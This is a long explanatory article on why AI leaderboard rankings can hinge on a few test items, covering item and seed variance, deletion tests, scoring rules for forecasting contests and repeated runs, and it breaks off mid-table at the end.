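# When a few items decide an AI evaluation leaderboard

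## How a leaderboard turns item scores into a ranking

An AI leaderboard is a table that ranks AI systems by their results on a common test. The test may consist of forty physics problems, a thousand exam questions, or millions of votes by people who compared two chatbots' answers. The leaderboard's maker reduces each system's results to one number, usually an average, and sorts the systems by it. An average doesn't show which questions a system did well on, so two systems with almost the same average may have succeeded on quite different questions. A handful of questions, or luck in a single run, can decide the order at the top.

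The benchmarking organization Artificial Analysis, for example, computes its Intelligence Index from nine sets of tasks. When it launched the fifth version on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These scores are rounded, so the gap between the top two could be anything from just above zero to just under two points. Newer models took the top two places in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and GPT-6.2 Astra is second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Behind them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Opus 5.5 (59) are again one point apart. Opus 5.5 had gained a point in three weeks, perhaps because Artificial Analysis regraded every model on one of the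 nine sets of tasks that month.

Developers and corporate buyers watch the index closely, according to VentureBeat, and small gaps in score can affect how much they spend. At their top settings in October, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27, so a buyer had to decide whether a lead of about three points was worth paying eight times as much.

Claims of progress in AI have also rested on test scores for decades. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a 1987 speech test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the best AI could not beat simple statistical methods. That result helped make funding scarce for years. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification contest, set off the deep-learning boom. More recently, some researchers have concluded from benchmark scores that language models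 forecast world events as well as people do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) urges caution about that conclusion.

Developers also test new models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a pathogen, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. They often compare the score with a threshold or a human baseline instead of a rival model's score, but it is the same kind of average, so a few items can decide the result here too.

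### The table behind the ranking

The ranking comes from a larger table with one row for each system and one column for each item. An *item* is a single scored unit of the test, such as a question or a task. Each cell holds one system's score on one item, and the mean of a row is that system's *aggregate score*.

In this invented example, three systems each tried six tasks five times. Each cell gives the fraction of those five attempts that succeeded.

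| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| System B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| System C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| A minus B | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.07 |

System A's scores add up to 4.0, B's to 3.6 and C's to 2.4. Dividing these totals by six gives the means, so the leaderboard order is A, B, C. The bottom row shows the *paired differences*, which are A's score minus B's score on each item. B did better than A on three items and equally well on two. A is first because of item 6, while C is last with or without that item.

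Each row on a leaderboard is a model at a particular setting, and the setting can matter more than the model. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index with brief reasoning and 58 with the maximum. Many leaderboards also publish a *composite score*, which combines several tests and can give their items different weights. Artificial Analysis gives a tenth of its index to CritPt, a set of 40 research-level physics questions, and another tenth to HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions from many fields. One CritPt question can therefore move the index by a quarter of a point, and one HLE-Diamond question by a hundredth. Four CritPt questions would be enough to cover the printed gap between first and second place in October.

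Which model leads also depends on which tests the index includes. In October, Opus 5.5 led only three of the index's nine tests, and five other models shared the remaining six. The research group Epoch AI's own composite index shows the same pattern. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on that index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering tests alone.

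### What goes into a cell

The simplest item score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, but somebody still has to decide what counts as right. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, a system passes a task only if its work passes every check. On AutomationBench, a set of office workflows, a system's score is the percentage of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke any rule. All-or-nothing scoring creates larger score gaps between systems on a single item.

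Forecasting tests need other scores because a forecaster answers with a probability. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower Brier score is better. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and a higher score (closer to zero) is better.

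| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |

The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so one confident wrong forecast can cancel the gains from many good ones. Rankings based on log scores are therefore more sensitive to single questions.

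Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests between people and AI systems, uses a relative version called the *peer score*. It is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the other participants on the same question, multiplied by 100. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and two others give it 60% and 40%. If the event happens, the first forecaster's peer score is about +49. If it does not, the score is about −90. The peer score adjusts for hard questions, on which everyone does badly, but it makes a forecaster's result depend on who else took part.

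Votes are a different sort of item, since each vote compares two systems and leaves the rest of the column blank. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, where visitors pick the better of two chatbot answers. By November 22, Arena (2026) had collected about 9.2 million votes on 427 models. To get from votes to a ranking, the usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every competitor *i* a positive strength *s* and assumes that

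P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that would make the observed votes most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the leaderboard's maker can choose the scale. Most leaderboards use the chess scale, on which a system rated *d* points above another should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's list with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. By this formula, Carbon should win about 51 of every 100 direct comparisons with Argon.

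Ratings like these can also be part of a composite score. One of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, AA-Briefcase, has AI judges compare reports and other office documents in pairs. Artificial Analysis turns the judgments into ratings with a variant of Bradley-Terry that allows for unreliable judges, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. The test makes up 15% of the index, so a rating gain of 100 points adds 0.75 points to the index.

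### Two kinds of chance, and an uneven spread

Any score from a limited set of items is uncertain, and the usual measure of the uncertainty is the *standard error*. Imagine giving the system many different tests of the same size, with items from the same source. Its scores would scatter, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that scatter. For a mean over *n* independent items it is roughly *s*/√*n*, where *s* is now the standard deviation of the item scores. System A's six scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, which gives a standard error of 0.13, about twice its lead over B. (That comparison is rough, because A and B took the same test; a proper one starts from the paired differences.)

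The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes. On the Arena list of mid-November, the top model had 4,273 votes and a margin of ±10 rating points. The second had about five times as many votes and a margin of ±5. Arena also reports a *rank interval*, the range of positions that are plausible for a model given the data. This interval ran from first to third for each of the top two models, and from first to eighth for the third.

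Scores are least precise on small tests. On CritPt's 40 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, but the standard error of a score in that range can be as large as 7 percentage points. On HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, it is about 1.5 points.

Where no simple formula fits, as with a rank, analysts use the *bootstrap*. They draw items at random from the table, with replacement, until they have a new test of the original size, then recompute the result. They repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the results estimates how much the score or ranking might have changed with a different draw of items.

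Chance affects a score in two ways. The first is *item variance*, the uncertainty that comes from which items happened to be in the test. CritPt's 40 questions are those left from a set of 70 after Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Other authors writing questions on the same subject would have ended up with a different 40, and some models would have scored higher on those.

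Items can also be correlated, so that a test has fewer independent items than it seems to have. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecasting test in which many questions depend on one election, with even odds beforehand. In the extreme case, where the election settles every question, a forecaster who honestly answers 50% throughout is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who answers as if one candidate were certain to win is equally likely to get a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The second forecaster does worse on average (0.5) but has an even chance of topping the leaderboard.

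*Seed variance* is the variation in a system's results when it retakes the same test, or when its developer retrains it, with different random choices. (A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator.) Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Grading can also add some randomness. In AA-Briefcase, a judge drawn from a panel of three decides each comparison of two documents. Artificial Analysis runs the CritPt questions five times and averages the results, but it runs HLE-Diamond only once.

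Repetition helps with one of these problems and leaves the other alone. If a test has *n* independent items and a system attempts each of them *k* times, then

(standard error)² = (*V* + *W*/*k*) / *n*

where *V* is the variance of the system's true success rates from item to item and *W* is the average variance from run to run on a single item. More runs shrink *W*/*k* toward zero. Nothing but more items will shrink *V*/*n*.

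*Item concentration* is the degree to which a small share of the items accounts for the difference between systems. Unlike seed variance and item variance, it is not a kind of chance, and anyone with the full table can calculate it. In the invented example the concentration is extreme, since A's whole lead over B comes from item 6. Seed variance matters little here, because A solved that item in all five attempts and B in none, so another run would probably look much the same. Item variance matters more, because a bootstrap draw of six items misses item 6 about a third of the time, and A cannot come out ahead of B without it.

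A lead that comes from only a few items can still be valid. Item 6 might be the only task in the set that resembles what a buyer needs done, in which case A should rank first. But the mean alone does not distinguish that case from a fluke, or from a lead made up of small advantages across the whole test.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these three matters. Repeated runs of one system measure seed variance and can show whether a gap is larger than the variation between runs, but not how the gap would change with other questions. Resampling the items, for example by bootstrap, measures item variance and gives error bars and rank intervals, provided the items resemble those that could have been used instead. Deletion tests measure concentration by looking for the smallest set of items or votes whose removal changes the leader. A small set proves that the lead is fragile, but not that those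 items are bad. Reanalyses of composite scores apply the same test to whole tests instead of single questions. Unlike the other methods, live forecasting contests use questions whose answers nobody knows when the systems submit their forecasts, and a later season with new questions can check whether the earlier ranking holds. Their weakness is sample size, because questions resolve slowly and one event may settle several at once.

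## Why a few items can carry a lead

Suppose systems A and B take the same test of *n* items, and let *d*ᵢ be the paired difference on item *i*. Then

A's mean − B's mean = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

A's lead is the mean of the paired differences. An item on which both systems score the same, whether both solved it or both failed, adds nothing to the lead, so the whole lead comes from the items on which they differ, and there are often few of these. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) charted the question-by-question results of many models on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Models with similar overall scores tended to succeed and fail on the same questions.

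Suppose system A gets 70 questions right on a 100-question test and system B gets 68. Both get the same 64 right and the same 26 wrong, so those 90 questions have no effect on which system leads. Of the remaining ten, only A solves six and only B solves four, which gives A its two-question lead. Removing two of the six that only A solves would tie the systems at 68 out of 98, and removing a third would put B ahead, 68 to 67.

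The *sign test* checks whether a 6–4 split could be luck by comparing it with ten tosses of a fair coin. Ten tosses split 6–4 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 75% of the time (p ≈ 0.75), so the result is hardly any evidence that A is better.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made the same count for real models on two public leaderboards. In the table, Winogrande and HellaSwag test everyday reasoning, and MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects.

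| Comparison | Questions | Only the leader right | Only the rival right | Lead in questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B | 1,267 | 121 | 120 | 1 | 1.00 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B | 10,042 | 295 | 249 | 46 | 0.054 |
| MMLU-Pro, 3rd and 4th place | 12,032 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro, 1st and 2nd place | 12,032 | 253 | 111 | 142 | < 0.001 |

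A lead can rest on a small share of the items and still be statistically significant. The top two models on MMLU-Pro differed on only 364 of 12,032 questions (3%), but those questions split 253 to 111, a result that chance is very unlikely to produce. The third- and fourth-placed models differed on only 52 questions, and chance could easily explain their 32–20 split.

In Kotawala's data, 11 of 40 comparisons of small models had gaps too small for the test to detect reliably. These included every gap of two points or less and none above five.

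### How many items would have to go

For a simple mean, anyone with the full table of scores can find the smallest set of items that A's lead depends on:

1. Calculate the paired difference on every item and add them all up.
2. Sort the items from the largest difference in A's favor to the largest in B's.
3. Remove the item at the top, subtract its difference from the total, and repeat until the total is zero (a tie) or negative (B leads).

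The answer is exact because each removal lowers the total by that item's difference, so no other set of the same size could lower it further. On a leaderboard with many systems, the analyst repeats the procedure against each rival and takes the smallest count.

When every item scores 0 or 1, the procedure adds nothing, because the number of deletions needed for a tie equals the lead in questions (2 in the worked example, 46 on HellaSwag). It is more useful with partial credit or probability scores, where one item can outweigh several others. In the previous section's six-item table, for example, removing item 6 alone puts B ahead.

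Statistics other than means, such as ratings computed from votes, need an approximation. Broderick, Giordano and Meager point out in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) that there are more than a billion ways to drop four data points from 400, and that checking them all at one second each would take 33 years. Their approximation estimates how much each data point influences the result, then removes the most influential points until the conclusion changes. The analyst then reruns the analysis without those points to confirm the change.

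They tried it on several well-known economics studies. One, a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, had estimated that access to credit lowered household profits by $4.55 per two weeks. The standard error was $5.88, so the sign was already in doubt. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of about $7.

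Broderick and colleagues show that a conclusion can be this fragile even without outliers. Its fragility depends mostly on the size of the effect relative to the spread of the data. A larger sample does not necessarily help. If the worked example were scaled up to 10,000 questions, A would lead by 7,000 to 6,800, with a 600–400 split on the questions where the two models differ. The probability of such a split by luck would now be below one in a billion, but removing 200 of A's wins, still 2% of the test, would erase the lead.

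### Putting a number on concentration

The deletion count depends on both the size of the lead and how unevenly the differences are spread. To look at the spread alone, one can calculate an *effective number of items*:

*N*ₑ = (Σ*d*²)² / Σ*d*⁴

If *m* items have differences of equal size and the rest have none, *N*ₑ is exactly *m*. If one difference is far larger than the others, *N*ₑ is close to 1. The formula is an illustration, not an established leaderboard statistic, though economists use one of the same form to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

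In the six-item table, the differences were 0, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0 and +1.0. Their squares sum to 1.12 and their fourth powers to 1.0048, so *N*ₑ is 1.12² / 1.0048, or about 1.25. If A had beaten B by 0.067 on each of the six items, the lead would have been the same, but *N*ₑ would have been 6.

The measure ignores which system won each item. It gives 10 for the 100-question example, and it would also give 10 if A had won all ten questions on which the systems differed. It therefore shows how many items the comparison depends on, but not whether the lead is safe.

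### What makes the differences uneven

The simplest cause is a short test. On a test of 30 right-or-wrong questions, each question is worth 3.3 points, so two models either tie or differ by at least 3.3 points. Tests of AI agents are often short because each task takes a lot of work to build and run. Wang notes that many of the leading ones have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100.

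A long test can also have few items that help rank the leading systems, if many are too easy or too hard. If every leading system solves 60 of 100 questions and none solves another 20, only the remaining 20 can rank them. Dropping easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did with 30 of the 70 in CritPt, makes gaps look larger without adding evidence. A two-question lead is 2.9 percentage points on a 70-question test but 5 on a 40-question test.

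Items that affect all systems alike have little effect on the ranking, even when there are many of them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the scores of 47 models on 3,691 questions with their scores on reworded versions. It flagged 215 questions, nearly 6% of the total, as suspicious, but removing them did not change the ranking. The rewording had made those questions easier or harder for models in general, rather than exposing particular models that had memorized them.

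The items that separate systems tend to be ones that a model can get right or wrong depending on how the test is run. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 freely downloadable models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups that varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of reading off the answer. On average, 95.7% of the lead between neighboring models came from items on which at least one of the two models' results changed with the setup. But such items made up 91% to 98% of the test for each pair, so a lead spread evenly over all items would have given a similar figure.

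The 100 items that best separated strong models from weak ones were the least stable. Their results changed with the setup for 96% of the models, compared with 85% for the average item. The winner led by only one item in one of the 26 setups and by three in another. In the other 24, the winner led by at least seven items, and usually by far more.

#### Steep scoring rules

One confident miss can cancel the gains from many hits. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of events a 99% chance and a rival gives each 90%. Each time an event happens, the first forecaster gains ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.095 in log score relative to the rival. Each time an event does not happen, the first forecaster loses ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30, so one miss cancels about 24 hits. Under the Brier score, a hit gains 0.0099 and a miss loses 0.1701, so one miss cancels about 17 hits.

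If the true chance of each event is 99%, the bolder forecaster is exactly right. Over 25 independent events, there is still a 22% chance of at least one miss, and one miss is enough to put that forecaster behind on log score. Falling behind on the Brier score takes at least two misses, which has a probability below 3%.

Capping extreme forecasts limits how much one question can lower a model's log score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, kept all probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible log score on a question was about −6.9. They trained copies of one language model with different scoring rules as the reward, then tested them on 965 new questions. The copy trained on the Brier score did better on that score (0.1648 against 0.1653), and the copy trained on the log score did better on the log score (−0.513 against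 −0.519). The gaps were so small that the choice of scoring rule decided which copy ranked first.

#### Questions with unequal base rates

Forecasters have more room to improve their scores on some questions than on others. A question's *base rate* is how often events of that kind happen, and a forecaster who always answers with the correct base rate *b* can expect a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). This score is 0.25 for an event with even odds and 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance.

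Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 even-odds questions, where a lower score is better. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the even-odds questions, and scores (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, and wins with a score of about 0.10.

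The rare-event questions make up half of the items but account for only 16% of the possible improvement over the base rates, and most of that comes from a few questions. A forecaster who would otherwise say 5% gains 0.9025 by foreseeing an event that happens, but only 0.0025 by ruling out one that does not. Typically, two or three of the 50 rare events will happen, and those account for about 95% of what a perfect forecaster could gain on the rare-event questions.

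#### Wrong answers in the key

Faulty answer keys matter more as scores approach the maximum. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. A system that scores 75% leads one that scores 70% by 50 questions, and the faulty ones are unlikely to account for that lead. But a system that scores 97.5% leads one that scores 97.0% by only five questions. The faulty keys could easily produce that lead, because a system gains a point on a faulty question by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

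Such items often barely separate strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which introduces a method that picks questions to suit each model, examined items of this kind and found that many had the wrong label.

Wrongly recorded outcomes cause the same problem in forecasting tests. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one set of questions that an AI search tool resolved. If a forecaster rightly gave an event a 99% chance but the record wrongly shows it did not happen, the forecaster gets a log score of −4.61, while one who said 90% gets −2.30. With enough such errors, a forecaster can score better by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting honest ones.

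### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Even with a perfect answer key and independent questions, identifying the better forecaster can take hundreds of forecasts. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which one forecaster knew the true probability of each event and the others gave that probability plus random noise. It repeated the contest a thousand times and compared log scores.

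With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose answers were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant in fewer than half of the contests.

A comment under the post gives a simpler example that needs no simulation. Suppose 51 independent events each have a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 45% while another always says 55%. The second forecaster scores better if at least 26 of the events happen, which has a probability of 24%. With 201 events, the second forecaster still has an 8% chance of scoring better.

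Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, worked out the sample size for a contest between AI forecasters and a prediction market, where traders' bets set a probability for each event. If the market's probability is *b*, the forecaster's is *p* and the true chance is *q*, the difference between their Brier scores on one question has a variance of

4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

A forecaster who stays close to the market therefore adds little noise to the comparison but also has little chance to show skill. For even-odds events and forecasts 15 percentage points away from the market, a one-sided 5% test needs about 0.139/*e*² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average edge of *e*.

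| True edge in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | about 350 |
| 0.01 | about 1,400 |

An edge of 0.02 is large under these assumptions. A forecaster who disagrees with the market by 15 points and gives exactly the right probability every time has an average edge of 0.15², or 0.0225. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and correlated questions would raise the numbers.

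### When a few items are enough

A lead from a few items can still be valid if those items measure the right skill, and in an extreme case one item is enough. Wang gives the example of a model that solves an important open problem. Nobody would complain about a sample size of one, because the chance of succeeding by luck is close to zero. But most attempts at such problems fail, and systems that all score zero can't be ranked. If the problems are easy enough for several systems to solve some of them, the usual statistical standards apply again.

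A small deletion count is also unsurprising, since test writers want questions that separate strong systems from weak ones, and removing the best of those will shrink any leader's advantage. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating results that fail their test as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them. For a leaderboard, that would mean somewhat different sets of questions.

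Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, re-ranked models on five benchmarks using only items that showed little sign of favoring one family of models over others of similar ability. They chose the items using one group of models, then ranked another group. The new rankings mostly agreed with the old ones, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, but the order of near-tied models could still depend on which items were included. For gaps under one point, they want leaderboards to show that the order stays the same with a different mix of items.

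In the 100-question example, the first thing to check is what A's six wins have in common. If all six are long calculations, the best follow-up is a new set of long calculations. If A clearly wins on those too, the six questions reflected a real difference in skill, though they were too few to establish it on their own.

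## What repeated runs of the same system show

Rerunning a system on the same items reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. With *n* independent items and *k* runs of each, the squared standard error of the system's score is (*V* + *W*/*k*)/*n*, where *V* is the variance in true success rates across items and *W* is the variance between runs on the same item. Extra runs shrink the *W*/*k* term but leave *V*/*n* unchanged. This is because a system's average on one item over *k* runs equals its true success rate there plus an error with variance *W*/*k*, and averaging over *n* items divides both variances by *n*.

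In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools. On the 26 hardest questions, the system averaged 44.2%, and their figures imply that *V* was 0.160 and *W* about 0.094.

| Questions | Runs of each | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 26 | 9.9 |
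| 26 | 5 | 130 | 8.3 |
| 26 | 64 | 1,664 | 7.9 |
| 130 | 1 | 130 | 4.4 |
| 1,664 | 1 | 1,664 | 1.2 |

The first three rows describe the real test, and the last two assume that somebody could write more questions of the same kind. Sixty-three extra runs reduce the standard error by only two points, while the same number of attempts spread over new questions would nearly eliminate it. With a fixed budget, it is better to use every available question once before repeating any. Analysts can miss this if they treat all 1,664 attempts as independent. Mustahsan and colleagues also print a formula that makes this assumption, which would give a standard error of 1.2 points for the 26-question test.

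Reruns help more in comparisons between two systems, because similar models tend to miss the same questions and that shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are paired question by question. Across many tests, Wang found that more of the remaining noise came from variation between runs than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two models must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or reruns. Pairing alone lowers that to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

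### Luck in training

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, encountered seed variance years before language models had leaderboards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), although the groups differed only by chance. The p-value is probably too small, since neighboring points on a learning curve resemble each other, but averaging five runs was clearly not a reliable way to compare two algorithms.

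According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five random seeds or fewer, and some reported the average of only their best runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases had a routine that searched for the best seed.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent experiment with language models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed that sets the random starting values, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The table compares the spread in scores across seeds with the standard error that comes from the questions (the paper's 95% margin divided by 1.96).

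| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The two shortest tests varied most. Madaan and colleagues concluded that seed variance is generally well below the 95% margin, but they were comparing one standard deviation with nearly two standard errors. The standard deviation across seeds was larger than one standard error in five of their 14 results (they tested MMLU in two formats). This could not happen if a new seed changed each answer independently, so luck in training must sometimes change many answers together. Wang's analysis also suggests this. Pairs of models that differed only in their training seed produced more "significant" differences on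 Natural Questions than would be expected by chance, and fewer on HellaSwag.

Training seeds matter most when comparing training methods. A leaderboard usually ranks one finished model, regardless of the luck in its training. The leaderboard in *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) compares both finished models and training methods, because several entries are the same model trained on different amounts of data. Systems must send each of 322 customer-support messages, in 12 languages, to one of three departments. The best recipe, trained with three different seeds, scored 96.6%, 96.9% and 95.7%, or 311, 312 and 308 correct answers.

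Any two of those three models gave different answers on 2.7% of the messages (about nine), so most of the changes cancelled out in the totals. The five leading trained systems differed from one another on 3.6% of the messages on average, only slightly more than runs of the same recipe did. Khan and K S calculate that the test can reliably detect gaps among these five only if they are at least 3.6 points, and the largest gap was 2.8. Even so, the recipe would have kept its rank with any of the three seeds, because its worst run beat the next trained system (95.0%) and its best trailed a general-purpose language model (97.2%). However, the rivals' scores came from single training runs and might also have changed in repeated runs.

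### Thirty-question contests

Scores on short mathematics tests vary much more between runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on two American high-school contests, the 30-question AIME of 2024 and the 40-question AMC of 2023, and on MATH500, which has 500 problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the text, but most of those in their main results table are between 3 and 8 on AIME and below 2 on MATH500.

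Spreads of that size can hide a real improvement or create an apparent one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The three Open-RS models are versions of it trained further by reinforcement learning, and their developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the reruns, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none significantly better than the original. DeepScaleR, which was also trained from the original, did improve on it, averaging 37.0%.

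Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Ten runs are enough to expose a lucky one, but they make the score only slightly more precise as a measure of mathematical skill. By the formula above, they reduce the standard error of R1-Distill's score from about 8.3 points to 6.9.

Reruns on one computer can also understate the variation. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds. The software that runs a model can give different results on different types of chip, so a leaderboard that collects scores from different laboratories includes this variation too.

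### How an early choice can decide a long task

An AI agent works in many steps, and each step's result becomes part of the next step's input, so a small random difference near the start can make two runs diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model runs commands and edits files) and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

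The scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the normal settings. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable next word, so in theory it should repeat itself exactly. But tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, occasionally change a word.

In one example, the model Qwen3-32B tried twice at temperature zero to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The two attempts matched for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One then searched a single file, inserted the code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The example shows that a chance difference between runs can decide whether a task succeeds, but not how often this happens. Runs in these experiments typically diverged within the first 1% of the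 text, so early divergence alone cannot explain why only some tasks switch between success and failure.

Scores seem to vary more between runs when the work is more complicated. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), agents carry out office workflows in real business software. One agent's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started in the same state each time. Scores varied most on tasks that involve several applications, perhaps because these give an agent more chances to make a mistake.

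#### Separating the work from the grading

On open-ended tasks, the grader adds randomness of its own. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Code Bench*, separated the grader's randomness from the model's. In their test, a model builds a complete web application from a written description, and an AI agent then clicks through it to see which functions work. They had three models build six applications five times each and graded every version once. They also graded one version of each application five times.

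| Model | Mean score, five new versions | Standard error | Mean score, one version graded five times | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 3.95 | 51.3% | 1.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% | 5.00 | 45.7% | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 3.47 | 37.6% | 0.99 |

Tran and colleagues attribute 92.5% of the variance for Gemini, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude to the building and the rest to the grading. The building shares are too high because they include some grading variance, since each new version was also graded once. Subtracting that variance lowers Claude's share to about 64% and barely changes the other two.

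Gemini's results show how repeating only the grading can mislead. The versions that Tran and colleagues kept happened to be good ones, and regrading them consistently gave 37.6%, nearly twice Gemini's average over five fresh attempts. Gemini trailed Claude by 8 points on the kept versions and by 28 on the fresh ones. The three models ranked in the same order both times, which supports the conclusion that luck is more likely to change the order of models that are nearly tied than of models with a large gap between them, but six applications are a small sample.

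### Which items flip

If a system solves an item with probability *p*, two runs will disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That probability is 50% for an item that the system solves half the time, 18% at a success rate of 90%, and 2% at 99%. Disagreements therefore cluster on items of middling difficulty for that system. The difficulty labels that a test's authors assign in advance may be a poor guide to which items these are.

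In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimization problems, one agent tried each task three times. The agent was the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro working in the Claude Code scaffold.

| Authors' label | Tasks | Solved in all three runs | Solved in one or two | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Medium | 41 | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| Hard | 34 | 1 | 10 | 23 |

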